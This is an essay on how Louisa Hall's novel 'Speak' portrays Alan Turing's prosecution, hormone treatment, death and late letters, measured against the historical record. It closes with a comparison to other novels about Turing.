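The historical Turing liked *Snow White*. Hodges writes in his biography that Turing saw it in Cambridge in 1938 and afterwards enjoyed chanting the couplet the witch recites as she dips an apple in poison. Biographers have often recalled those lines because of the apple found by his bed when he died. Hall's Turing instead discusses words from the scene in which the queen questions the mirror.

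## The prosecution, and how far the portrait follows the record

Two years before his death, the historical Turing reported a burglary at his house, and the investigation led to his own arrest. The late letters in Hall's novel cover these years. Evidence that emerged after the novel was published has changed parts of the historical account.

### The arrest and the guilty plea

Turing was charged under an 1885 law, quoted by the legal website Above the Law, that punished "any act of gross indecency" between men, in public or private, with up to two years in prison. In late 1951 he met Arnold Murray, who was nineteen, in Manchester. Murray stayed a few times at Turing's house in Wilmslow, south of the city, where they had sex on the three occasions that the charges covered. An acquaintance of Murray's later broke into the house and stole about £50 worth of goods.

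Turing told the police but made up part of his account to hide the relationship. A week later they asked him to repeat it, and he couldn't remember what he had invented. The legal writer David Allen Green calls asking for the account again an old police trick in ITV News' *'Old police trick' revealed Turing's gay relationship* (2013). Turing then gave the police a five-page statement that described the relationship in detail.

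However, the police also had information from the burglar. Jonathan Swinton (2026), in *Some new Turing letters from the time of his trial*, published a letter from Turing to Philip Hall, the mathematician who had taught him at Cambridge. In it, Turing says the burglar "gave us away" when the police caught him. He had heard that the police often didn't prosecute such cases, but thought they could not ignore a burglar's information without causing "bad feeling in the underworld".

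The police arrested Turing and Murray on 7 February 1952. Turing pleaded guilty at Knutsford, in Cheshire, on 31 March. According to *Alan Mathison Turing (1912-54)*, from King's College, Cambridge, his brother talked him into the plea, which saved their mother from learning the truth through a trial. Turing gave Philip Hall different reasons. He thought fighting the charge might bring a longer sentence, and that an acquittal would deceive nobody. He also didn't want people to assume that "the dear boy could never have done anything so horrid".

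Turing pleaded guilty, but his wartime colleague Hugh Alexander wrote that Turing did not think he had done wrong and "would rather have been imprisoned than admit to it". Alexander wrote this after Turing's death, in a letter to Turing's mother, Sara, who blacked out the paragraph before giving the letter to King's College. Imaging specialists in Cambridge recovered the words in 2020 at the prompting of Turing's nephew Dermot Turing, who described the recovery in his book *Alan Turing: A Relative Story*. Swinton printed the text in *I need a hero, apparently* (2025).

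Alexander was consoling a bereaved mother, so he had reason to describe her son's conduct favorably. But she wanted the passage hidden, and Turing's remark about the "dear boy" supports Alexander's account. In his letter to Philip Hall, though, Turing did not write as a campaigner. He conceded that if there had to be such a law, the police ought sometimes to enforce it, and supposed it might as well be against him.

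### Probation and oestrogen

The judge put Turing on probation for a year, on condition that he submit to treatment by a doctor at the Manchester Royal Infirmary. Popular accounts have him choosing between prison and chemical castration. In 2025 Swinton objected that the judge had offered only prison or probation, and that the hospital gave Turing the choice of hormones later. Swinton corrected himself a year later. Turing had typed a note for Philip Hall before the trial and added the court's sentence to it afterwards. The note shows that the purpose of sending him to a psychiatrist was always to give him oestrogen, so the popular account is closer to the truth than Swinton first thought.

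Oestrogen was supposed to suppress his sexual desire. Turing told Philip Hall in April 1952 that he was "obliged" to take it, although the doctors who had promoted the treatment in *The Lancet* three years earlier recommended it for consenting patients. He understood that its effects would wear off, and added, "I hope they're right." Andrew Hodges refers to injections in *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook*, part of his website. Swinton, drawing on Hodges's biography, describes nine months of pills, then three months with an implant, which Turing had removed as soon as the year ended. The evidence for the implant is mainly the memory of a friend, probably the logician Robin Gandy.

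Turing kept his post at Manchester University, but the government considered him a security risk after his conviction and no longer let him work for its codebreaking agency, GCHQ. He talked openly about the trial in the computing laboratory and treated the law as absurd. That summer he went to Norway, having heard that Scandinavia had dances for men only.

### Death, inquest and pardon

Turing died on 7 June 1954, and his housekeeper found him the next day. The post-mortem report, which survives with the inquest depositions (Turing Digital Archive, *AMT/K/6*), gave the cause as cyanide poisoning, and the coroner's verdict was suicide. His mother, Sara, never accepted the verdict. She thought he had been gold-plating a spoon with home-made potassium cyanide and had poisoned himself by accident.

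There was indeed a plating experiment in the next room, with the current still running. Hodges argues that Turing arranged it so that anyone who wished to, especially his mother, could believe his death was an accident. This is possible, but it treats the best evidence for an accident as evidence of a plan. The philosopher Jack Copeland has argued that the inquest did not establish suicide, partly because nobody tested the apple by the bed for cyanide. Hodges has better evidence from Turing's friend Nick Furbank, who recalled that Turing had talked of suicide before. Turing had also made a will that February, naming Furbank as his executor. Suicide remains the likelier explanation, but it is not certain.

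If Turing killed himself, the hormones may not have been the reason. The treatment had ended more than a year earlier, and Dermot Turing told The Sunday Post that the case "was all in the past by the time he died". Hodges thinks Turing was still in danger, but now because the state could not tolerate a gay man who knew its secrets and travelled abroad. In March 1953, police across the north of England had tried to intercept a young Norwegian coming to visit him.

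Gordon Brown, then prime minister, apologised for Turing's treatment in 2009, and the government issued a royal pardon on 24 December 2013. Such pardons usually go to people found innocent, at a relative's request (Highfield, *Alan Turing Granted Royal Pardon*). The justice secretary, Chris Grayling, called Turing "an exceptional man with a brilliant mind" in the announcement (Satter, 2013, *UK finally pardons computer pioneer Alan Turing*).

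Hodges objected that talent and rank should not decide who escapes a criminal law. Dermot Turing was also unsure that the pardon "added a great deal", though he told PinkNews in *Alan Turing's nephew* (2015) that it had drawn attention to other convicted men. A 2017 law pardoned those who had died automatically but required the living to apply. Dermot Turing complained in the Royal Society's *Alan Turing's law* (2017) that the government lacked the courage to treat the living as well as the dead.

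### The conviction in the late letters

Reviewers of "Speak" write much more about Turing's machines than about his trial. His conviction is certainly part of the story, since the publisher's description begins with it. In her interview with Orbit Books, Hall said she wanted to find what was human in unfamiliar situations, giving "a scientist undergoing hormonal manipulation" as one example.

Foster describes a man who swings between vigour and resignation, which suggests how the novel's later letters may sound. The historical Turing found it harder to feel resigned. In November 1952, he told Gandy that he was going to try another psychiatrist, and that it "would be something" if the man could make him more resigned. His surviving letters from that year are full of jokes.

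In one of those jokes, made shortly before the trial, the historical Turing told his friend Norman Routledge that he would no doubt emerge "a different man, but quite who I've not found out." Hall's Turing ought to face this problem, because he holds in the mind-set letter that a person is a pattern of thinking. A drug given to the body might change that pattern, and then it would be unclear which version a machine should preserve.

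### Did persecution make him sympathise with machines?

Hall told The Rumpus that the people involved drew her to the history of artificial intelligence. She named Ada Lovelace, Turing, Weizenbaum and the women who were the first computer programmers. All of them, she said, had at some point been told that their intelligence or humanity was inferior. She was moved that they championed artificial intelligence, as if they understood better than others what it was to be "considered slightly other than human."

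The best evidence for applying this to Turing is his letter to Routledge, which Letters of Note prints as *Yours in distress*. After announcing his guilty plea, Turing mentions a broadcast in which he discussed thinking machines with Jefferson, the neurosurgeon. He then says he fears that people may one day use a mock syllogism: Turing believes machines think, Turing lies with men, therefore machines do not think.

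In the syllogism, Turing expects his opponents to connect his sexuality with his belief in thinking machines, and he worries that they will use his conviction to discredit his argument. He doesn't suggest that he and the machines suffer the same injustice, or that his own treatment led him to that belief.

The dates also count against tracing Turing's interest in thinking machines to his prosecution. He published *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* in 1950, more than a year before his arrest, and had already asked for "fair play" for machines in a 1947 lecture. Hall could reply that the law had made him a potential criminal for his whole adult life, and that he knew this long before his arrest. That is true, and the dates don't rule out this version of her idea. But no document shows Turing drawing the connection himself, and his work on computation is enough to explain his interest.

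Hall's other examples give her argument little support. Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything", and in 1950 Turing treated this as an objection he had to answer. Nazi Germany had classified Weizenbaum, a Jewish refugee, as less than human, yet he became one of the best-known critics of artificial intelligence. People who have been treated this way may be as anxious to reserve the word "human" for people as to extend it to machines.

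Hall's idea fits Chinn, a character she invented, much better than it fits Turing. In her first chapter, Chinn's classmates refuse to let him sit at their lunch table because he talks like a robot. He and his only friend then spend their weekends programming, sure that computers will save them. Contempt leads Chinn to love machines, but there is no such link in the record of Turing's life.

The ban on the babybots can also be compared with Turing's case. Texas destroys the dolls but allows MARY3, which has no body. The English court left Turing free to think and publish while it had doctors alter his body.

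But the dolls' offence is being too much like people, whereas Hall thinks society treated Turing as not quite a person. The babybots had also done harm by the time Texas banned them, because they had drawn children away from other people, although the children fell ill only after the dolls were gone. The law punished Turing and Murray although they had harmed nobody. A reader can therefore pity the dolls without thinking the ban was as unjust as the conviction.

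### The woman who could not have read the late letters

The largest departure from the record is the person Hall's Turing writes to, Christopher's mother. Utterly Interesting, a history website, names her as Frances Isobel Morcom, and the Trinity College, Cambridge, catalogue entry *Morcom, Frances Isobel (1875-1941), sculptor* shows that she died in 1941. That was eight years before Jefferson's lecture and eleven before the trial, so the real Mrs Morcom could not have received the Jefferson letter or anything about the prosecution.

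The opening pages of Hall's British edition do not mention that she has extended Mrs Morcom's life. They carry only the usual disclaimer that characters and events not "clearly in the public domain" are fictitious. Hall probably kept Mrs Morcom alive so that Turing would have one listener throughout. A reader who knows when she died could instead take the late letters as addressed to a dead woman, which would suit a novel about people talking to those they have lost, but in the Jefferson letter Turing reminds her of their trip as one would remind a living friend.

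| Part of the portrait | In the historical record | In the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Chris's death and the trip to Gibraltar | Both happened in 1930 | Hall keeps both |
| Spirits that move between bodies | Turing believed in them in about 1932 | Hall's Turing remembers the belief but has given it up |
| The Fibonacci sequence | Turing studied it in his last years to explain patterns in plants | Turing and Chris investigate it at school |
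| The reply to Jefferson | Turing made it in print, as an argument about thinking | It becomes a private argument about grief |
| A machine to hold Chris's mind | Turing wanted to build a brain, but no document mentions one for Chris | Hall invents the plan |
| Letters to Mrs Morcom | Turing wrote to her in the early 1930s, and she died in 1941 | Hall invents the letters and continues them into the 1950s |

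Because Mrs Morcom is his only correspondent, the novel also leaves out the friends the real Turing confided in. He wrote to Routledge and Philip Hall about the arrest, and to Gandy about psychiatrists and holidays. Lyn Newman, a writer married to his colleague Max Newman, found him more human after the trial made his private life public. Several of these friends were gay, and he could be rude and funny with them. The novel's Turing has to explain himself to his friend's mother, so he seems lonelier than the Turing of the archives.

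### A voice from the biographies

Hall took Turing's grammar and diction from the letters in Hodges's biography, though she found his mathematics harder to master than his voice. Adam Roberts, reviewing the novel in *The Guardian*, was not persuaded by the voice, which he found too stiff, with improbably exact word counts. He also read the character as autistic. Foster thought the plot might have worked without Turing's letters or Mary Bradford's diary, but she found them "by far the two most enjoyable voices".

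The historical Turing could be stiff with Mrs Morcom. After Christopher's death he told her that he could not have found "another companion so brilliant and yet so charming and unconceited". Three years later, in the letter printed by The Marginalian, he wrote, "I was so pleased to be at the Clockhouse for Easter." He wrote as a polite young man to an older woman, so Hall was right to make the early letters formal.

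Hall's Turing is more of a performer than the real one. In the mind-set letter, he corrects his own choice of word and ends with a rhetorical question about bodies and machines. In the real letter of 1933, Turing offers comfort in plain statements.

Roberts's objection is stronger for the later letters. By 1952 the historical Turing was telling Routledge that Philip Hall had been "in the same racket" during the war, and he summed up the burglary of his house as "A pretty story!" He might have remained more formal with Mrs Morcom had she lived, but twenty years of friendship would probably have loosened his manner. The letter to Philip Hall came to light too late for the novelist to use, but the one to Routledge was available in time.

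Turing's fiction is further evidence against the portrayal of him as stiff and isolated. In late 1952 or early 1953, he began a short story about the encounter that led to his arrest. Sarah Dillon, who studied the six surviving pages, argues in the University of Cambridge's *Alan Turing's story* (2026) that they show a playful and literary man. The story moves between the thoughts of Alec Pryce, a scientist, and Ron Miller, a young man he picks up, as each tries to guess what the other wants. Dillon found that Turing borrowed this technique, and some of the plot and phrasing, from Angus Wilson's novel *Hemlock and After*. The story is not enough to establish whether Turing was autistic, but he was plainly interested in how other people think.

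### Two other fictional Turings

Janna Levin, a physicist, explicitly describes her Turing as autistic. In the excerpts she published from her 2006 novel, *A Madman Dreams of Turing Machines*, he neither uses nor understands metaphors. Levin was wrong about that, since the historical Turing used a metaphor when he told Philip Hall that he had "played my hand very badly". Like Louisa Hall, she draws on the Morcom friendship and the letters to Christopher's mother, but she tells the story in the third person. Her narrator confesses to being a liar, so the reader knows from the start that Levin has invented some of the story.

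Will Eaves went further in *Murmur* (2018), which won the Wellcome Book Prize and which The Irish Times describes as a fictionalised account of Turing's arrest, castration and death. He called his Turing figure Alec Pryor to avoid giving Turing words he never used. The name is close to Alec Pryce, the name Turing gave himself in a short story he wrote.

Hall kept Turing's real name and wrote his sections as first-person letters, a form that historians use as evidence. A reader who finds a few of her sentences under Turing's name on a quotations page could easily take them for his. Eaves's readers are much less likely to make that mistake. But Hall's approach also lets her Turing refer to real parts of his life, such as Jefferson and Gibraltar, and lets a reader who knows the history see where she has changed it.
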